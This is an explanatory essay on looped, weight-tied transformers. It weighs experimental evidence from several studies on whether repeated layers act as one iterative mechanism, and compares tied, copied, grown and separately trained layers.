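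Each pass of Huginn works on both the previous pass's output and the input text, so the description "on its own output" is incomplete. The added input does not by itself make the description wrong. The enzyme LovB adds a new building block in every round, and biochemists still say that it extends its own chain. However, LovB's finished chain keeps a trace of every round, whereas Huginn's state loses an old answer about two passes after the input changes. Most of what earlier passes contribute to Huginn's state lasts only as long as the input keeps supporting it.

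## Tied layers compared with copied and separately trained layers

A network built from copies of one layer gives the same outputs as a loop over that layer, so comparing their outputs can't show whether the copies are one mechanism or several. When Xiong and colleagues set the blocks of an untied network equal, the network reproduced the looped model's predictions and loss exactly.

Experiments on untied networks test what layers learn when training can make them different. If separately trained layers come to do the same job, a network can repeat a step without tied weights. Otherwise, tying may be part of the reason looped models repeat steps.

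### Working along a list

In one group word problem, the input is a sequence of shuffles of four cards, each one of the 24 possible rearrangements. The model has to give the overall rearrangement after each shuffle. A network could solve this by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which would cover 32 shuffles in five rounds.

The looped models that Zhang and colleagues trained worked along the list instead. On each pass, the stretch of correct answers at the start of the list grew by a roughly constant number of positions. That number depended on how many passes the models had during training:

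| Passes allowed in training | Positions needed per pass | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for each position | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 for each position | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 for every 2 positions | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 for every 4 positions | 4 | 4.00 |

The models worked only about as fast as training required, but this pattern had limits on other tasks. With the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, models that needed to cover four positions per pass covered only about 2.5. Models that tracked whether a string of digits contained an odd number of ones always covered at least about one position per pass, however many passes they had.

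These results fit unusually well with the idea that one mechanism acts repeatedly on its own output. Extra passes continued the same work. Some of the card models, which had trained with about eight passes on lists of 32, got 69% of positions right after eight passes and 97% after 16, although accuracy fell to 78% after 48. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the hidden state at one position partway through a run. The damage spread only to later positions that the model had not yet solved, and nearly all of it went through the attention in the block's first layer. This suggests one part of the block does the same job on pass after pass. The fixed-point objection doesn't apply here, because the measurements were made while the model was still working out the answers.

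However, one pass does not always complete a step. When training allowed two passes for each position, each new answer took two passes on average. If the mechanism is whatever extends the answer by one position, that model takes two passes to apply it once, while the faster models apply it several times per pass.

To test whether tying matters, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of distinct layers while keeping the number of layer applications at 12. They did this once with the width of the hidden state fixed, and again with narrower states for networks with more distinct layers, so that all the networks had about the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy on lists of length 64, twice the longest length in training.

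| Layers and passes | Four cards, equal width | Four cards, equal parameters | Five objects, equal width | Five objects, equal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 12 passes | 21% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 layers, 6 passes | 27% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 3 layers, 4 passes | 30% | 27% | 17% | 5% |
| 4 layers, 3 passes | 30% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 6 layers, 2 passes | 32% | 25% | 23% | 5% |
| 12 layers, 1 pass | 26% | 15% | 15% | 5% |

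Zhang and colleagues emphasize the results with equal parameter counts, where the untied network did worst on the card task and every network with three or more distinct layers failed to learn the harder task. They conclude that reusing weights is necessary to learn that task. But those networks also had narrower hidden states, which may have been too small to represent 60 rearrangements. At equal width, the single repeated layer did worst on both tasks.

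All the networks in the table except the untied one are strict loops, including those with three, four or six layers that failed on the harder task, so a lack of tying can't explain their failure. The number of passes may matter as much as whether the network loops.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that tying leads the network to learn to work along the list rather than combine pairs. Their evidence that ordinary transformers combine pairs comes mainly from earlier research. Their own comparison of tied and untied networks measures accuracy, which doesn't show how the untied layers reached their answers.

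### Following a path

In *Inside the Loop* (2026), Sesodia, Sock and colleagues gave looped and untied models a task much like Wu, Hu and Zhang's graph problems, with 16 nodes in a circle and paths of one to 15 arrows. The looped model ran a four-layer block eight times, and the untied model had 32 separate layers. The table shows how many of five training runs solved the task at three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

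| Learning rate | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

A model with 32 separate layers can learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates, so testing only the highest rate could wrongly suggest that it can't.

The two models differed in more than tying. Only the looped model received a learned vector marking the current pass, and only its layers began training with zeros in the matrices that write to the hidden state. With these zeros, each layer initially added nothing, which could by itself make fast training more stable. The untied network also had about eight times as many parameters. When Sesodia and colleagues removed the pass vectors, three of four looped runs still solved the task, which leaves the zeros as a possible explanation.

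These two features were not enough, even combined with tied weights. A loop with 16 layers and two passes had all three and failed in all five runs at the highest rate.

Sesodia and colleagues then used linear probes to find the first layer at which each node on the path became readable from the hidden state. The table gives one run of each kind for paths of four arrows.

| Network | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
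|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |
| Untied, rate 0.001, with extra scoring | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |

Since each pass takes four layers, a linear probe can read about one new node per pass in the looped model after an initial delay. In the untied network, the probe finds no nodes for 25 layers and then finds all four in quick succession. In another untied run, the first node became readable at layer 17 and the others from layer 25 onwards. These late readings don't prove that the network computes the nodes late, because it might hold them earlier in a form that a linear probe misses.

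In the last row, the extra scoring means that training also scored the untied network's predictions after layers 8, 16 and 24. Two of five such runs solved the task at the highest rate, and in both the nodes appeared more gradually. A network can therefore move along the path in stages without tied weights. In these experiments, though, the untied network did so only with the extra scoring, while the looped network did so without it.

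As in the work on shuffles, the number of steps per pass depended on how many passes the loop had. Loops with 16 passes usually followed about one arrow per pass on a path of eight, while loops with four passes followed several. One run with 16 passes reached the right answer even though most of the nodes in between never became readable.

A further test casts some doubt on the simplest account, that every pass looks up the arrow from the current node. Sesodia and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from one run into a second run. When the two inputs had the same arrows but different starting nodes, the model usually finished the first run's path. When the inputs had the same starting node but different arrows, a simple lookup should have continued from the first run's current node along the second run's arrows. This happened more often than chance in only one of five models with eight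 passes, and in at most 19% of cases in that model. The copied state evidently carries more than the current node, or the block uses it in some other way.

On other tasks, untied networks learn just as well as loops. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. On sums of 32 numbers, a model with 12 separate layers got 100% right, one layer repeated 12 times got 99.6%, and a single layer used once got none. On synthetic school math problems, eight separate layers and one layer repeated eight times both scored 73.2%. Depth mattered far more here than whether the layers had their own weights. But equal scores don't mean that the networks worked in the same way. At the middle learning rate, Sesodia and colleagues' two models both solved the path problems, but the nodes became readable at very different depths.

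### Layers that start as copies

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start shallow and grow during training by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle, until the larger version has 24 layers. As with Ouro's duplicated layers, further training can change each copy separately.

The finished models still resembled looped ones in some ways. In a grown model and two looped models with four-layer blocks, the relative size of attention's contribution rose and fell every four layers. In the grown model and one of the looped models, one layer in every four also depended directly on most of the layers before it. Kapl and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of a shared form of iterative computation, implicit in grown models and explicit in looped ones. But the patterns only describe how much each layer contributes and which layers it depends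 on, so two copies could match in both respects and still carry different information.

Kapl and colleagues ran a more direct test by repeating layers after training. They repeated a block of four middle layers in grown models that had never run as loops. This raised accuracy on a word-copying task to up to twice its original level, whereas an ordinary model rarely benefited. Most of the gain came from the first repetition. Accuracy usually peaked at the second and often fell with further ones.

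A block can thus do useful work on its own output even if it never received that output in training. The benefit probably doesn't come from a general tolerance of disruption, because swapping layers harmed the ordinary model about as much as the grown one, yet the ordinary model gained little from repetition. Swapping did the most harm to a model that looped four layers with no other layers before or after them.

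### Layers that training pulls together

*T-REX* averages separate layers to make a loop. The resulting models handled unfamiliar mazes, distance problems and paths through graphs better than both untied models and models with weights tied from the start. *T-REX* attributes part of the benefit to letting the layers differ early in training, which can help the model escape poor solutions that trap a tied one. A network may therefore learn a repeatable step more easily if its layers don't have to share weights throughout training.

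Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model with an added loss term that encouraged each block of four layers to resemble the next, without requiring them to be identical. By the end of training, the weights of neighbouring blocks had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or higher. The added term raised accuracy on a set of simple reasoning tasks from 47.5% to 57.2% and barely changed perplexity, from 7.40 to 7.38. A single four-layer block looped six times reached nearly the same accuracy, 56.9%, but had a much worse perplexity of 8.79.

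Nearly equal weights in neighbouring blocks were therefore enough to get the loop's advantage on these tasks. But cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so the blocks' weights could have been similar in pattern but different in size.

### Layers that become alike on their own

Separate layers can also become alike without anyone copying them or pushing them to match. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied simplified transformers with no MLPs and a simpler form of attention. Each input contains examples of a linear rule, y = w*·x, where w* is a list of numbers hidden from the model. The model has to predict y for a new x.

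Ahn, Cheng and colleagues fixed most of the weights in advance so that each layer improves an implicit estimate w of the rule:

w(i+1) = w(i) − Aᵢ ∇R(w(i))

Here R measures the squared error on the examples, and ∇R is its gradient. Each layer i has its own matrix Aᵢ, which adjusts the size and direction of the correction. The researchers gave three layers separate random matrices and trained them. In five such experiments, the matrices all approached multiples of one matrix, the inverse of the inputs' covariance. The covariance describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction.

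The layers weren't copied from a common source and shared no parameters. They became alike because the same kind of correction was useful at every depth. Similarly, separate weights in some vision networks became nearly equal because their training data were similar. Ahn and colleagues also proved that some sets of layers that differ only in scale bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach them.

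*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) found that tying layers could change the best matrix, even when the layers otherwise differed only in scale. To see why, suppose the inputs have two dimensions, with a spread of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other. The directions vary from prompt to prompt, so a layer can't favour either. A layer with matrix A turns an error e in the estimate into e − AWe, where W multiplies the two parts of the error by 1 and 4 respectively. The table starts from an error of (1, 1).

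| Layers | Error after the first | Error after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with step sizes 1 and 0.25 | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Tied, with step size 0.4 | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.36, 0.36) |
| Tied, with a turn | (1.8, −0.9) | (0, 0) |

Two separate layers can use a different step size for each direction, but a tied layer uses the same step size twice, and no single value removes both parts of the error. A tied layer can still remove both if its matrix rotates the correction as well as scaling it, as the matrix with rows (0.4, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) does. Ott proved that for two tied layers in two dimensions, the best matrix includes such a rotation when the prompt has at least 15 examples.

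The separate layers and the tied layer with a turn both remove the error, but through different steps. Layers that are equal up to scale are therefore not simply a loop that training left slightly unfinished.

### Similar work with different weights

The idea that separate layers can repeat a kind of work predates the current interest in looped language models. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) studied residual networks for images, whose blocks, like transformer layers, add their output to their input. The early blocks tended to change the hidden state substantially. The later ones made small changes, mostly in directions that reduced the loss, and removing any one of them usually had little effect. The paper called this iterative refinement, although each block had its own weights.

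They also held that a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time, so they tried two ways of reusing a block. In one, they ran the last block of a trained network 20 more times with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, but the test set had only about 51 such images.

In the other experiment, they made the later blocks share weights from the start of training. The hidden state's values grew explosively, and the network performed badly on new images. The network recovered when each use of the shared weights had its own normalization settings, which Le and colleagues would call relaxed sharing. With about a third of the parameters, the repaired network misclassified 6.62% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6.13% for the network with separate blocks.

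"Refining the state" thus describes the later blocks accurately but very broadly, since it covers blocks that could not simply replace their separate weights with one shared set. If fitting this description were enough to make blocks one mechanism, most of the later layers in a deep network might count as one mechanism.

### Common origin, present equality or continued sharing

The philosophers' tests for sameness did not settle which kind of similarity matters most. These networks help because they separate three things that occur together in an ordinary loop. Using the networks to decide when layers count as one mechanism goes beyond what the researchers wrote.

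| Network | Common origin | Equal weights now | One stored set now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied-layer network | If someone made it by copying | Yes | No |
| Grown network | Yes, for the duplicates | No | No |
| Finished *T-REX* model | Merged from several layers | Yes | If the program stores the average once |
| Ahn and colleagues' transformer | No | Up to scale | No |
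| Later blocks of a residual network | No | No | No |

Common origin is the least convincing basis for counting mechanisms. It would count the duplicated layers in a grown network as one mechanism no matter how different training made them, and the layers of the simplified transformer as separate mechanisms even if they became nearly identical. It also gives no clear answer for *T-REX*, whose final block derives from every layer.

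The origin of a layer's weights helps explain how the layer came to work as it does. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, only eight of 22 models learned the five-object task from scratch with one pass per position. The researchers then took weights from successful models and retrained them with fewer passes. All four attempts succeeded, and the speed doubled from one position per pass to two. The old weights evidently gave the new models a method that was hard to find. But the change in speed shows that we can't tell from the origin of a block's weights what the block will do on a single pass.

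Whether layers currently have equal weights is a better basis for sorting them into types. It puts the layers of a copied-layer network into one type, whatever their history. But exact equality is too strict a requirement in general, since a single training step can end it. The layers of the simplified transformer take the same kind of corrective step with different strengths, and it would be odd if that difference alone kept them from being instances of one type of mechanism.

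If blocks can differ slightly and still count as the same type, we need a criterion for which differences matter. Two blocks whose weights have a similarity of 0.98 may still do different jobs, because a small difference might affect the part that a task depends on. Conversely, the untied network that revealed its nodes gradually may have followed one arrow after another with quite different weights. The layers' behavior is therefore better evidence of a common type than the similarity of their weights. Neither shows how many blocks the network has, because identical copies are still stored as separate blocks.

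Of these criteria, only continued sharing distinguishes a loop from a network of exactly copied layers. The count depends on whether the layers share weights while the model runs. When Kapl and colleagues made a grown model repeat four of its layers, one stored block ran twice, the second time on its own output. The count is the same even though the block had never run as a loop before.

Zhang and colleagues identified the MLP weights that seemed to matter most during a chosen range of passes, then perturbed them. The damage was no greater within that range than outside it, because the layers are tied and every pass used the perturbed weights.

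The finished *T-REX* model raises an objection to counting mechanisms by stored blocks. Its layers are equal, so a program can store the averaged weights once or store a separate copy for each layer, and the outputs will be the same. It seems strange for the number of mechanisms to depend on how someone saved a file. The best reply is that the choice has effects as soon as anyone edits or retrains the model. This is a good reason to count stored blocks, but it matters much less for explaining one answer from a model whose weights never change again.

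Tying the weights also guarantees very little about what each pass computes. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a one-layer loop can reproduce any ordinary transformer, subject to a technical limit on the size of its hidden states. If the original has R distinct layers, the looped layer needs about R times as many attention heads and an MLP about R times as wide, so it can hold all the original layers side by side and use a different one on each pass. The same block runs every time, but the computations on different passes have no more in common than the original layers do.
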